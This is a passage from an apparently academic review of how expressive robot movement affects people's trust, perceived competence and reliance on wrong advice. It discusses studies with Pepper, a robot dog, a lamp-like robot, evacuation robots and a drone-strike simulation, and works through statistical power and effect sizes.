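Earlier work makes the rise in oxytocin less surprising. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, oxytocin fell in people who spent time with the robot seal Paro, and those with the lowest levels were the most willing to meet it again. According to the paper, stress raises oxytocin, and merely arriving in an unfamiliar laboratory may do so. Being interrupted and repeatedly misheard is stressful, so the rise could reflect irritation rather than a judgment about the robot as a social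 partner. Stress explains less fully why oxytocin was most closely linked to distrust with the expressive robot, if that difference holds up.

### Errors of manners and errors of fact

Nearly all of Pepper's errors would be rude or foolish in a person. Topoglu and colleagues chose them as violations of cooperative norms, and none were mechanical failures. This makes it hard to tell two explanations apart. De Visser argues that expressiveness raises expectations that the robot then fails to meet. If so, any failure, including dropping a cup, should reduce trust more in an expressive robot than in an inexpressive one. But if people are reacting to a social violation, only errors that look inconsiderate or intended should have this larger effect, and dropping a cup should reduce trust in both robots about equally.

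An experiment could separate these explanations by having an expressive robot and a still one make the same two kinds of error, interrupting people in some sessions and misreading a label in others. The answer would matter for household robots, which will probably make more practical mistakes than rude ones. Either explanation might apply when a robot nods attentively and then brings the wrong medicine, since the nod suggested that it had listened.

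Friendliness can also soften the effect of errors. Xu and colleagues describe a study by Hoffman and others in which Pepper was more likeable when it spoke warmly, and the warmth offset the negative influence of its errors. That study varied the robot's words, so it doesn't contradict a result about gestures and nods, but it does count against any general rule that errors do more harm when a robot is more sociable.

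### Order and sample

Every man in the main experiment met the faulty Pepper last, after two interactions without errors. By then he may have been tired, or bored with choosing survival items, and either could have lowered trust and influence. This weakens the evidence that errors caused the fall. The order matters less when comparing the expressive and still versions, because both groups went through the same sequence, though a still robot might become boring sooner.

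Order also mattered in Topoglu's dissertation, where first impressions changed how people responded to the same performance later. In a follow-up over four consecutive days, people who started with a faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to a working one, and people who started with the working robot showed less prefrontal activity when they switched to the faulty one.

Topoglu and colleagues addressed the problem with validation analyses that separated the conditions better in time and varied their order across participants (counterbalancing). They report "small, directionally consistent support" for the main results, which is reassuring but much weaker than a full replication.

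All the participants were young men, and Ayaz and colleagues suggest testing women, mixed groups, other cultures and other robots next. Results may differ for women, because the effect of social cues on trust varied significantly with the proportion of women in the sample across the studies that Xu and colleagues combined.

### What 25 people per group can show

Defenders of expressive robots can reply that the experiment was too small to detect the benefit they expect. With n people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

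d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, at the usual 5% threshold. For n = 25 this is 0.79. Xu and colleagues' averages put the effect of movement on trust at between 0.41 and 0.65. An experiment of this size would detect the lower figure only about 30% of the time, and the higher one a little over 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance, researchers would need roughly 95 people per group for the lower figure and 38 for the higher one.

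The design also made effects of reliability easier to detect than effects of expression. Each man met Pepper both with and without errors, so his trust could be compared between the two, but he met only one of the two versions. If a man's trust scores before and after the errors correlated at 0.6, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of errors as small as 2.8 × √(2 × 0.4/50), or 0.35 standard deviations. The smallest effect of expression it had the same chance of detecting was more than twice as large. The experiment could therefore show a clear effect of errors and miss a similar effect of expression.

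The reply also weakens the case against expression. To show that errors reduce trust more in an expressive robot, a study must compare the loss of trust in the two groups. If changes in trust vary between people about as much as trust itself does, a small study could reliably detect the difference only if it were also about 0.8 standard deviations. Small studies that do find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size. The evidence that errors damage trust in both kinds of robot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they damage it more in an expressive one.

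Both effects could still be real, and then the balance would depend on how often the robot fails. Suppose expression adds g to trust when the robot is right and takes away an extra l when it is wrong. If the robot is wrong a fraction p of the time, the average change is

g(1 − p) − lp

which is positive only when p is below g/(g + l). With a gain of 0.4 and an extra loss of 0.8, expression would raise average trust only in a robot that was wrong less than a third of the time. Errors probably don't add up this neatly, since a mistake may colour the interactions that follow it, and that would lower the threshold. The sum also treats every increase in trust as a benefit, including trust that the robot hasn't earned.

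## Whether expressive movement makes a robot seem more able than it is

Expressive movement could lead people to trust a robot more than they should by making it seem more able than it is. Expression has inflated a robot's perceived competence if people rate it as more competent when it moves expressively, even though it performs no better.

### What counts as inflation

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Perceived Robot Capability*, distinguish what a robot can do from what people believe it can do. They showed 20 people two videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal, one lasting 2.3 minutes and the other half as long. Viewers rated how capable the robot was of doing 14 household tasks, including laundry and pet care. The faster robot averaged 4.00 out of 7 and the slower one 3.66, which was not a significant difference. Viewers noticed the extra speed, but some didn't think it made the robot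 better at anything else.

In a second study, the robot sometimes dropped the meal and sometimes chatted about basketball with a man washing dishes. The chat made people think the robot was better at physical tasks, although it didn't improve the robot's physical skills. The researchers call this over-perception. The study varied speech and not movement, but it shows that a social signal can raise people's estimate of an unrelated ability.

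Asking people which tasks a robot can do lets researchers compare the answers with what it can actually do. Suppose a robot can do 8 of 14 tasks. People who see it move plainly think it can do 6, and people who see it move expressively think it can do 9. Two of the three added tasks correct an underestimate, and only the third is an overestimate. Most experiments instead ask for a general rating of competence out of 5, 7 or 9, which can show that expressive movement raises perceived competence but not that it makes people overestimate the robot.

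### A robot that reacts to its own results

The main evidence that expressive movement makes a robot seem more able than it is comes from an experiment with animated films. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) tested whether techniques from film animation make a robot easier to understand and improve people's opinion of it. Dooley, a Pixar animator, animated a model of PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot, doing four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, showing a person into a room and asking someone to plug it in.

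In some versions the robot showed forethought. For example, it looked around the door handle and scratched its head before reaching for the handle. In some versions it also reacted to the result, raising its torso slightly and rolling away at a lively pace after a success, or sinking and leaving slowly after a failure. The plain versions contained only the movements the task needed, modelled on those of the real PR2.

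The researchers recruited 273 viewers through mailing lists and Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed each viewer one of the four combinations of forethought and reaction. Viewers first watched four clips that stopped before the robot acted, and for each one wrote what they thought the robot was trying to do and how sure they were. They then watched four clips of the outcomes, two successes and two failures. After every clip, they rated the robot from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Their ratings of competence and intelligence were so strongly correlated (r = 0.83) that, for the outcome clips, the researchers averaged the two into one score for how smart the robot seemed.

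| What varied | What viewers rated | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the result | How smart the robot seemed | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Success | How smart the robot seemed | 3.86 | 4.74 |
| Success | How confident the robot seemed | 3.96 | 4.68 |
| Forethought | How sure they were of their own interpretation | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Forethought | How appealing the robot was | 4.27 | 4.83 |
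| Forethought | How approachable the robot was | 4.54 | 5.05 |

Reacting to the result raised the robot's smartness score by 0.86 points, about as much as succeeding did (0.88). Every viewer saw two successes and two failures, so performance was the same with and without reactions, and the higher score meets the definition of inflation. Judging by the published standard errors, the effect was about half a standard deviation. Each viewer gave four ratings, which are not independent, but the effect would still be more than four standard errors if everyone had given the same rating four times.

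The researchers conclude that a reaction helps whether the robot succeeds or fails, and suggest that a robot can soften the impression left by a failure by acknowledging it. Their averages don't establish this, because they combine the two outcomes. At least two patterns would produce almost the same published figures:

| Possible pattern | Failed, no reaction | Failed, reaction | Succeeded, no reaction | Succeeded, reaction |
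|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction helps equally after both outcomes | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Reaction helps only after success | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

In the first pattern, a robot that fails and looks disappointed seems as smart as one that succeeds and shows nothing. In the second, looking disappointed doesn't make a robot seem smarter, and only a happy exit does. The second pattern is less plausible because it implies that viewers gave an expressionless robot no credit for succeeding. Patterns in between are also possible, so the experiment leaves open how much looking disappointed makes a failed robot seem smarter.

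Viewers may also have had a good reason to think the reacting robot smarter, since a robot that slumps after failing appears to know that it has failed. In the films, the robot had no such knowledge because an animator created its reactions. If a real robot reacted because it had detected the result, part of the 0.86-point difference would be deserved, but the ratings do not separate that part from the rest.

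Looking thoughtful before acting made the robot more likeable but didn't significantly change how competent, intelligent or confident it seemed. This forethought also made viewers surer that they knew what the robot was about to do, but didn't make them right significantly more often (p = 0.37). The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained one of two verbs, such as "open" or "enter" for the door. This is a crude test, because a viewer who wrote that the robot was showing someone the way would have counted as wrong. The task affected accuracy much more than forethought did. Viewers' answers counted as right for 84% of the door clips but only 29% of those in which the robot showed someone into a room.

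The extra certainty is a problem because a person who is confident about where a robot will move next may stand closer to it, and in this experiment confidence rose without any measured gain in accuracy. Dragan and Srinivasa, by contrast, scored their legible paths on whether people guessed the goal early and correctly.

All of this evidence comes from short films of an animated robot that differed from the real one. Its torso, for instance, exceeded the real torso's speed limits. Takayama and colleagues expected reactions to a physical robot to be similar but stronger. Wallkötter and colleagues' experiments with NAO give a reason to doubt that, because differences that were clear online shrank in person.

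### When a pause looks like thought

Film animators often use a pause to show that a character is thinking, and one study found that a pause can make a real robot arm seem more intelligent. The study, *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025), used Geister, a board game in which each player has good and evil ghosts that look the same to the opponent. Players want to protect their good ghosts and have their evil ones captured, so they have reason to hide or fake their intentions when they move a piece.

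Ten people aged 20 to 30 watched a small robot arm move a game piece forward one square. In the standard version, the arm moved slowly, with long stops. Each of six other versions sped up one phase of the movement or shortened one stop. People rated the arm as more intelligent when it stopped for 2.0 seconds before lifting the piece than when it stopped for 0.2 seconds (p < 0.05). When the same ten people watched the movements on video, the difference was not significant.

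This is weak evidence. The researchers collected seven ratings and compared six versions with the standard one, both in person and on video. If they tested every combination, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and they report three. The effect of the pause could be real, but a larger study would need to replicate it.

It also seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which an arm that stopped while carrying a cup looked less competent. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

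- **The task.** A player in a game of hidden pieces has something to think about, while an arm handing over a cup has little to decide. If observers ask which kind of robot would move like this, as Zhou and colleagues' timing model assumes, a stop suggests deliberation in the game and a lost target in the handover.
- **The moment.** The game arm stopped before it lifted anything, when a person might still be choosing. The cup arm stopped after it had committed itself.
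- **The alternative.** Zhou and colleagues compared a stop with no stop. Tashiro and colleagues compared a long stop with a short one, in a movement that was otherwise slow and full of stops, so the short one may have looked careless.
- **The question.** Someone can seem intelligent for taking time over a move and incompetent for halting halfway through a simple job. The game study asked about intelligence, and the cup studies about competence.

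An experimenter could test the first explanation by having a robot arm pause for two seconds before picking up a cup, either when there is only one cup on the table or when it has to choose from five. If the pause raises ratings only when there is a choice, people are interpreting it as thought about the task.

Hiroshima University's *That 'uhh... lemme think' face you make?* describes a study in which 40 students watched videos of an android called Nikola taking 2.5 seconds to answer a question. Nikola seemed to be thinking more when it furrowed its brow than when its face stayed neutral. A chatbot that displayed dots during the same pause gave an even stronger impression of processing information, probably because people know what the dots mean. The students rated how thoughtful the android looked but not how able it was, and it always answered "Of course!"

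A robot that is computing can look switched off if nothing shows that it is busy. Takayama and colleagues mention that even roboticists have mistaken robots that were planning for idle ones and narrowly avoided being hit by an arm. This is a good reason to show that a robot is busy, provided that it is.

People may also interpret a movement meant to convey a specific message as a sign of a general quality, such as intelligence. Before testing the robot arm, Tashiro and colleagues asked eight men to move a piece to show that they wanted the opponent to take it. Most held the piece longer before lifting it. When the arm did the same, observers instead rated it as more intelligent.

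### A lamp that leans and looks

Viewers of the animated films could see whether the robot succeeded, but people sometimes infer ability without seeing any performance. *Attentiveness* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2024) compared an attentive version of a simple robot with an inattentive version and a baseline. As one would expect, people who met the attentive version reported higher affective trust. They also reported higher cognitive trust and kept less distance from the robot.

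*Cognitive Trust in HRI*, a later paper that all three of these researchers worked on, gives more detail. The robot resembled a desk lamp, and it looked at people and leaned towards them as they described their plans for the future. Participants said that its attentiveness implied competence and made it seem capable of complex tasks, but the paper points out that they had no information about its competence.

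The researchers' explanation is that people expect a machine to do a job but not to pay attention to them, so when a robot exceeds their expectations by being attentive, they assume it has other advanced abilities too. One student who worked with an attentive robot dog in the later study said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is".

This reasoning is partly sound, because following a person across rough ground or turning towards a speaker requires sensing and control, and a machine that can do these things is probably more advanced than one that can't. But it is a mistake to treat skill at locating a person as evidence of skill at solving that person's problem. The robot dog's movement wasn't even evidence that it could locate a person, since a hidden operator was steering it.

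*Warning*, a University of Manitoba paper, uses the term "expectation discrepancy" for the gap between what people expect of a robot from its looks and actions and what it can do, and notes that people may be disappointed when they discover it. De Visser proposes the same mechanism for the loss of trust in the expressive Pepper. The lamp's owners would be in a similar position if they asked it for help with a complex task and it failed.

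The lamp study is limited evidence that expressive movement makes a robot seem more able than it is. It measured trust but did not directly measure perceived competence, and the link to competence comes from participants' explanations afterward. People often give plausible reasons for feelings that have other causes, and participants may, for example, have trusted the lamp because they liked it.

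### When people can see the robot perform

Competence ratings depend heavily on performance once people can observe it. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel gave 30 students 12 visual puzzles to solve beside the same kind of lamp-like robot. For ten students the robot answered every puzzle correctly, for ten it got eight of the 12 wrong, and for ten it looked at the puzzles but gave no answers. When the robot answered, it pressed a button, and a screen then showed whether it was right. Seven students in the first group, one in the second and two in the third said they would trust its solution to a difficult task.

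Students in the third group saw a robot apparently studying the puzzles and still didn't assume it could solve them. However, a robot scanning a screen is less flattering than one paying attention to you, and the robot wasn't attentive to the students in any group. The study shows that people use information about a robot's performance when they have it, but it doesn't show that this information removes an impression that attentiveness has already created.

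The robot dog study comes closer, since it varied both the dog's attentiveness and how well it searched. Eighty students took turns with the dog to search for cubes, and it either found useful ones or mostly failed. They rated its competence on the nine-point RoSAS scale at 7.03 when it had searched well and 5.5 when it had searched badly. The paper reports no effect of attentiveness on this rating. But attentiveness did raise scores on the trust questionnaire when the dog performed badly, so people may see that a robot is poor at a task and still feel they can count on it. The questionnaire doesn't measure whether they then act on its advice.

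Other results also suggest that expression adds little when people can judge the work itself. Viewers of Apple's lamp found the expressive version more intelligent in conversation and other social tasks, but not significantly more intelligent in practical ones. Students who played the Tower of Hanoi with a real NAO gave the social and non-social versions similar scores on the Godspeed questionnaire, which covers perceived intelligence.

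Takayama and colleagues' viewers seem to be an exception, since they saw every outcome and still thought the reacting robot smarter. But their robot succeeded exactly half the time and did a different task in each clip, so viewers could learn little about its ability and its manner could count for more. The puzzle robot either made no mistakes or was wrong two times out of three, and the screen showed each result. If this explains the difference, expression will inflate perceived competence most for robots with mixed records, and for tasks such as giving advice, where people may not find out for months whether the robot was right.

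### Whether the impression wears off

A simple model shows why it matters how long a study lasts. Suppose people begin with a guess about how often a robot will succeed and hold it as firmly as if they had already watched ten attempts. They guess 50% for a plain robot and 70% for an expressive one, and both really succeed half of the time. After *n* real attempts, the average estimates differ by

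(7 + 0.5n)/(10 + n) − (5 + 0.5n)/(10 + n) = 2/(10 + n)

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points at the start to 10 after ten attempts and 5 after thirty. In that case, expressive movement would make a robot seem more able than it is mainly in early use, and a household robot that does several chores a day would lose its unearned advantage within weeks.

The gap doesn't close if expression also changes how people count errors. If they excuse one in four of the expressive robot's failures because it seemed to be trying, they will settle on an estimated success rate of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.375), or 57%, instead of the true 50%, however long they own it. Some students excused the attentive dog this way. One said, "Just like me, it sometimes missed things or made mistakes."

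Two broad papers on robot design suggest that the impression of greater ability fades with experience. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review, argues that in longer interactions people adjust their first impressions to what a robot shows it can do. For instance, if a robot looks able to handle objects but fails with heavy ones, their expectations become more realistic. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) also argues that expectations converge on what a humanoid repeatedly demonstrates. It adds that smoothness, tempo and hesitation continuously signal competence and often override expectations based on appearance, so movement may keep shaping the impression while performance corrects it.

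Direct tests are few and mostly short. In *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026), 40 people discussed personal concerns with a robot called Navel in three rounds, all in under an hour. With half of them, Navel made lively facial expressions, spoke warmly and remembered earlier topics, while with the others it kept a neutral face and a distant tone. Its competence was the same in both versions.

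The warm Navel scored higher on affective trust (5.07 against 4.36, p = 0.009). It also scored higher on cognitive trust (4.63 against 4.30), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.087) and the figures changed little from round to round. People who explained their cognitive trust mentioned what Navel had said more than how it had said it.

This result doesn't rule out an effect. The difference in cognitive trust was about half a standard deviation, about the same as the effect of reactions in the animated films. A study with 20 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The three rounds also couldn't show whether people would correct their impressions of the robot, because Navel interpreted cards from an invented divination deck and nobody could tell whether it was right.

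In *Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*, a student thesis at the University of Twente, Woertman (2024) had participants meet one robot that engaged in joint attention (attending to the same thing as the person) and one that did not. Joint attention had no effect on trust, either immediately or a week later. Trust scores from the first session strongly predicted those from the second, which suggests that first impressions can last when people learn nothing new in between.

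Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, observed people with a companion robot in a real house over three weeks, as it did 14 tasks either correctly or with errors. They varied the robot's errors but not its expressiveness. Repeating the study with an expressive and a plain version of the robot would show whether people still overrate the expressive one's ability after a few weeks of watching it work.

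Researchers also don't always ask participants about competence. Rogel and colleagues, for example, left the competence scale of RoSAS out of their study of Reachy Mini, so we can't tell from it whether the robot seemed more able when it looked happy.

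## Whether people follow an expressive robot's wrong advice

A robot that seems more capable than it is does harm mainly when people act on that impression, above all by following its wrong advice. Researchers have studied for more than a decade how robots persuade people with gestures, but they have seldom had the robots give advice they knew was wrong. When they did, they did not always report separately how people responded to it.

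### Gesture, gaze and persuasion

In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) had a robot make suggestions to 32 people, with or without vocal cues, such as tone of voice, and bodily cues, such as gestures and gaze. People complied more when the robot used these cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones. The researchers had in mind diet coaches and evacuation robots, whose advice is usually worth following. But they only counted how many suggestions people followed, so the study can't show whether gestures make bad advice as persuasive as good advice.

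Other experiments on persuasion have the same gap. In Abdi, Tojib and colleagues' *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism* (2022), 89 people asked a virtual hotel concierge what to see in a city. The concierge was Pepper using only text on its tablet, Pepper speaking and gesturing, or an android with a human-like face and voice. People said they were more willing to follow the more humanlike concierges. The attractions were fictional, so the recommendations were neither right nor wrong, and nobody had to act on them. Pepper didn't feel more like a person when it spoke and gestured (3.22 out of 7) than when it used text (3.41), while the android scored 5.03.

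People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. For *In Sync*, Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues (2023) built a flexible rod on a stand that could bend in time with a person's upper body. The 51 participants rated it as more trustworthy when it moved in sync with them than when it didn't, but they were no more willing to spend money in a trust game.

Stanton and Stevens (2014) included wrong advice in *Robot Pressure*. They had 59 psychology students play 48 rounds of the shell game on a screen, trying to follow an object hidden under one of three cups while the cups changed places. NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, sat beside the screen as a teammate and asked for the student's answer. In eight rounds it tried to help by agreeing with a right answer or correcting a wrong one. In another eight it argued for a wrong cup.

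The robot looked either at the student or at the screen when it asked for an answer. For some students its head also seemed to follow a cup, and for some its body swayed gently as if it were breathing. Students changed to the robot's answer more often when the cups moved fast (32.3% at the highest speed) than when they moved slowly (16.4%). When the robot looked at them, students changed their answer more often at the highest speed but less often at the three lower speeds (p = 0.039 for the interaction between gaze and speed). Stanton and Stevens suggest that the robot's request to change an answer may have seemed illegitimate on easier rounds, where students were probably surer of their answer. Between people, a direct gaze can make illegitimate requests less likely to succeed.

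These figures combine right and wrong advice, but most of the advice must have been wrong, because when the robot was helping, it had nothing to correct if the student was already right. A student who was right 70% of the time would hear about 2.4 useful corrections and eight misleading ones, so about 77% of the robot's disagreements would be wrong. At the two higher speeds, the robot's gaze also made students' own first answers less accurate, before it had offered an opinion. In the hardest rounds, its gaze then made them more willing to take advice that was usually wrong.

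The evidence for this is limited. The sixteen interventions covered four speeds and two gaze directions, with only two per combination, so one changed answer could move a student's rate for a combination by 50 percentage points.

The breathing and cup-tracking movements had no significant effect. Many students didn't notice the robot's head following the cups because they were watching the cups. Many noticed the breathing, but it didn't change what they did. Perhaps movement affects how people respond to advice only when it is directed at them, as a look is.

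### Following a pointing hand

Pointing is one of the simplest ways a robot can give advice. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, showed 106 students 48 short videos in which a hand pointed at one of two toy boxes or straight down. The hand then disappeared, and three seconds later a feathered wand popped out of one of the boxes. Each student saw a human hand, a robot hand with five fingers, or a three-fingered gripper. When the hand pointed at a box, the wand came out of that box only half the time, so the pointing didn't help students predict where the wand would appear. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each box while they waited.

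| Hand | Box it pointed at | Other box | Comparable box after it pointed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 496 ms | 338 ms | 225 ms |
| Five-fingered robot | 359 ms | 209 ms | 243 ms |
| Gripper | 435 ms | 359 ms | 290 ms |

Students looked longer at the box that the human hand (p = 0.03) or the five-fingered robot hand (p = 0.039) had pointed at than at the other box. The difference was not significant with the gripper (p = 0.286). Merwin and colleagues conclude that students used the pointing gestures of the human and five-fingered robot hands but not those of the gripper.

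The last column makes that conclusion less certain. The human hand's point increased looking times by 271 milliseconds compared with a downward point, the five-fingered robot hand's by 116 and the gripper's by 145. By this measure, the gripper guided students' eyes slightly more than the humanlike robot hand did. Merwin and colleagues used the same measure to test whether people who trusted a hand more also followed its points more, and found no link. Students reported more trust in the five-fingered robot hand than in the human one, although its points affected their gaze less.

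People lost nothing by looking at the wrong box, so the experiment measures what they expected, not what they would risk. *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, a study of a game in which people collect bricks with a humanoid robot, comes closer to a real choice. On the first move, participants could see a brick of the highest possible value, but the robot indicated another brick that was hidden from them. People chose the hidden brick in about 30% of cases. It was worth the same, so the advice wasn't wrong, but they gave up a certain best choice for one that could not be better. They may have trusted the robot too much or been trying to be kind to it.

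### The robot dog's wrong answers

*Cognitive Trust in HRI*, the experiment in which 80 students searched for cubes with a robot dog, comes closest to a direct test. The researchers varied the dog's expressiveness and competence separately and counted only the wrong advice that people followed.

The students had to decode a two-word message using symbols on five of the ten cubes placed in an outdoor area 30 metres square. Student and dog took turns looking for a cube. The competent dog found useful cubes, then stood beside them and spun round to attract attention. The incompetent dog found only one useful cube, and otherwise found useless ones or none.

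During the student's turn, the attentive dog followed closely. If the student found a useful cube, the dog ran and hopped about in a "happy dance". If the cube was useless, the dog shook its head and then lowered it. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react. A pilot study with 12 people had confirmed that they understood the gestures.

Each student then worked through nine puzzles with the same dog. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and the student had to pick the missing one from four options. The puzzles were large physical boards, so the dog could scan them and stand next to its choice. It chose correctly on the first three, which were easy, and wrongly on five of the remaining six. Students answered after seeing the dog's choice, and nobody told them who was right.

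Students who had searched with a competent dog copied its wrong answers about equally often whether or not it had been attentive. Students who had searched with an incompetent dog copied its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive. The effect of attentiveness on copying depended on competence (F = 4.61, p = 0.035), and ratings of cognitive trust showed the same pattern more strongly (F = 12.96, p < 0.001). Attentiveness seems to have made up for poor performance in both students' ratings and their behavior.

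For a design with four groups of *n* people, F converts to a difference in standard deviations by the formula

d = √F × 2/√n

Here d is the effect of attentiveness after a bad search minus its effect after a good one. With 20 students in each group, d is about 0.96 for copied answers and 1.6 for rated trust, so the dog's manner affected what students reported much more than what they did. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction is at least 1.25 standard deviations, so the estimate of 0.96 may well be too high.

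The most important comparison for overreliance is between the attentive and inattentive versions of the incompetent dog. For copied answers, it gave p = 0.05, right on the usual threshold, so a few students choosing differently could have moved it either way. The researchers used Scheffé's test, which is stricter than most, so the result is a little stronger than a typical p = 0.05. They found no significant difference in copying between the attentive incompetent dog and the two competent ones, but with groups of 20, this is weak evidence that the three were equally influential.

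In the interviews, 68% of the students with the attentive but incompetent dog described high trust, compared with 30% of those with the inattentive and incompetent one. One student in the first group said, "I trusted it not because it's always right", and added that the dog made him feel he could count on it. He was describing a belief about the dog's loyalty, which doesn't make its advice on a shape puzzle more accurate.

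### Warnings, guesses and what the dog had shown

Before each task, the researchers told students in every group that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. This warning should reduce overreliance, yet attentiveness still had an effect. The warning can't explain the differences between groups, since all of them heard it, but it may have made students readier to excuse the attentive dog's errors. People might be less forgiving of the same errors from an attentive robot sold as a finished product, but the experiment can't show whether they would be.

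The dog's performance in the search for cubes was poor evidence of its ability to solve puzzles, so students who copied wrong answers after a competent search were overrelying on it too. Students had some reason to trust every version of the dog, because they could check that its first three answers were right. The attentive dog's advantage came from how it had behaved outdoors, in a different task.

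Chance also affects how to interpret the scores. With four options, a student who ignored the dog and guessed would match its wrong answer a quarter of the time, or on 1.25 of the five puzzles. The match could be more frequent if the dog chose the most tempting wrong option, or less frequent if the student could solve the puzzle. If *g* is the rate at which people would choose the same wrong answer without the dog, and *c* is the rate at which they match it when the dog is there, then the share who really follow the dog is

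f = (c − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose, for example, that students matched 40% of an inattentive dog's wrong answers and 60% of an attentive dog's, a ratio of 1.5. If g were 25%, the true rates of following would be 20% and 47%, a ratio of more than 2. If g were 10%, they would be 33% and 56%, a ratio of about 1.7.

The researchers assigned students to the four groups at random, so chance matches should have been about equally common in each and can't easily explain the interaction. However, the raw percentages include these matches, so they overstate how often people deferred to the dog. A group that solved the puzzles alone would have shown how often chance matches occur. Mistakes also had no consequences, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ if they did.

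### People follow plain robots too

People can rely too much on a robot that shows no care or emotion. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

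In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the badly performing robot went into the wrong room on the way in and circled it twice. In the emergency, it lit up and gestured only to give directions, using white arms as pointers to send people to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 13 people who had seen the robot fail still followed it. The sample is small, but if the true rate were below 79%, all 13 would follow the robot less than one time in 20. The robot's advice here was doubtful rather than wrong, since there was an exit at the back. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had entered.

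The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. Participants may also have followed the robot for reasons that had little to do with trust. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes an experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research.

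When everyone follows a plain robot, an evacuation can't show whether expression would increase reliance. What a robot communicates may matter more when something competes with its advice. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained itself.

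*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave a robot's expressiveness more opportunity to affect people's decisions. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and they had to say which it had shown. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile. A reminder that mistakes could kill children encouraged them to take the task seriously.

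In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid that used facial expressions, gestures and speech, either in the room or projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference to their decisions. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement their final ones were right in only 53.8%.

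These figures allow a rough estimate of overreliance. With two possible answers, a robot that disagrees with a right answer must be wrong. If *a* is the share of first answers that were right and *r* is the share of those that people abandoned, then

final accuracy − share of answers changed = a(1 − 2r)

The left side is 53.8% − 58.3%, or −4.5 percentage points. Setting a to 72.1% gives an r of about 53%, so people followed roughly half of the robot's wrong advice. By the same reasoning, they followed about 72% of its right advice. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to avoid being much worse off. The estimate assumes that people's first answers were as accurate in rounds where the robot then disagreed as in other rounds, which should be true if the robot's opinions were random.

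In the second experiment, 423 people did the task online with one of three agents, which differed in how humanlike they looked and behaved.

| Agent | Face and gestures | Spoken reactions to choices | Identifications changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid on screen | Yes | Yes | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera | No | Yes | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its opinion as text | No | No | 65.1% |

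Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly increased trust, and that even a small increase deserves attention when lives are at stake. People changed their answers 2.8 percentage points more often when they disagreed with the humanoid than when they disagreed with the machine that used text. The humanoid's face, body and gestures added nothing compared with the machine that spoke.

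Even the small effect is uncertain. Each person faced about six disagreements, for a total of more than 800 decisions per agent. If those decisions were independent, a gap of 2.8 points would be about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. Holbrook and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.011), but their test also included how people responded when the agent agreed with them.

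People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which fits the idea that people rely more on robots that seem capable. But participants didn't rate the humanoid as significantly more intelligent than the text-based machine (4.00 against 3.97 out of 5), and expression hardly affected reliance in this task.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge how well an agent suits its task. A machine with a camera already looks suited to classifying images, so a smile adds little. Expression might matter more when a robot gives advice about other people's intentions or feelings, but it may not be enough to make a robot seem suited to moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer".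 Such comments may not predict behavior, since Robinette and colleagues' study shows that people may follow a robot even when they have good reason to doubt its competence.

Alan Wagner worked on the evacuation experiment, the study of explanations and the drone simulation, so these three studies are not fully independent evidence of overreliance on plain robots.

### Why the dog kept its influence and Pepper lost it

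The robot dog's attentiveness helped it keep its influence after it performed poorly. In the experiment by Topoglu and colleagues, Pepper's expressiveness seemed to do the opposite, since lower trust affected people's decisions only with the expressive version. The two experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Robot dog | Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Finding useless cubes or none | Irrelevant remarks, illogical reasons, interruptions |
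| Timing of errors | From the start | After two interactions without errors |
| Body | Four-legged | Humanoid |
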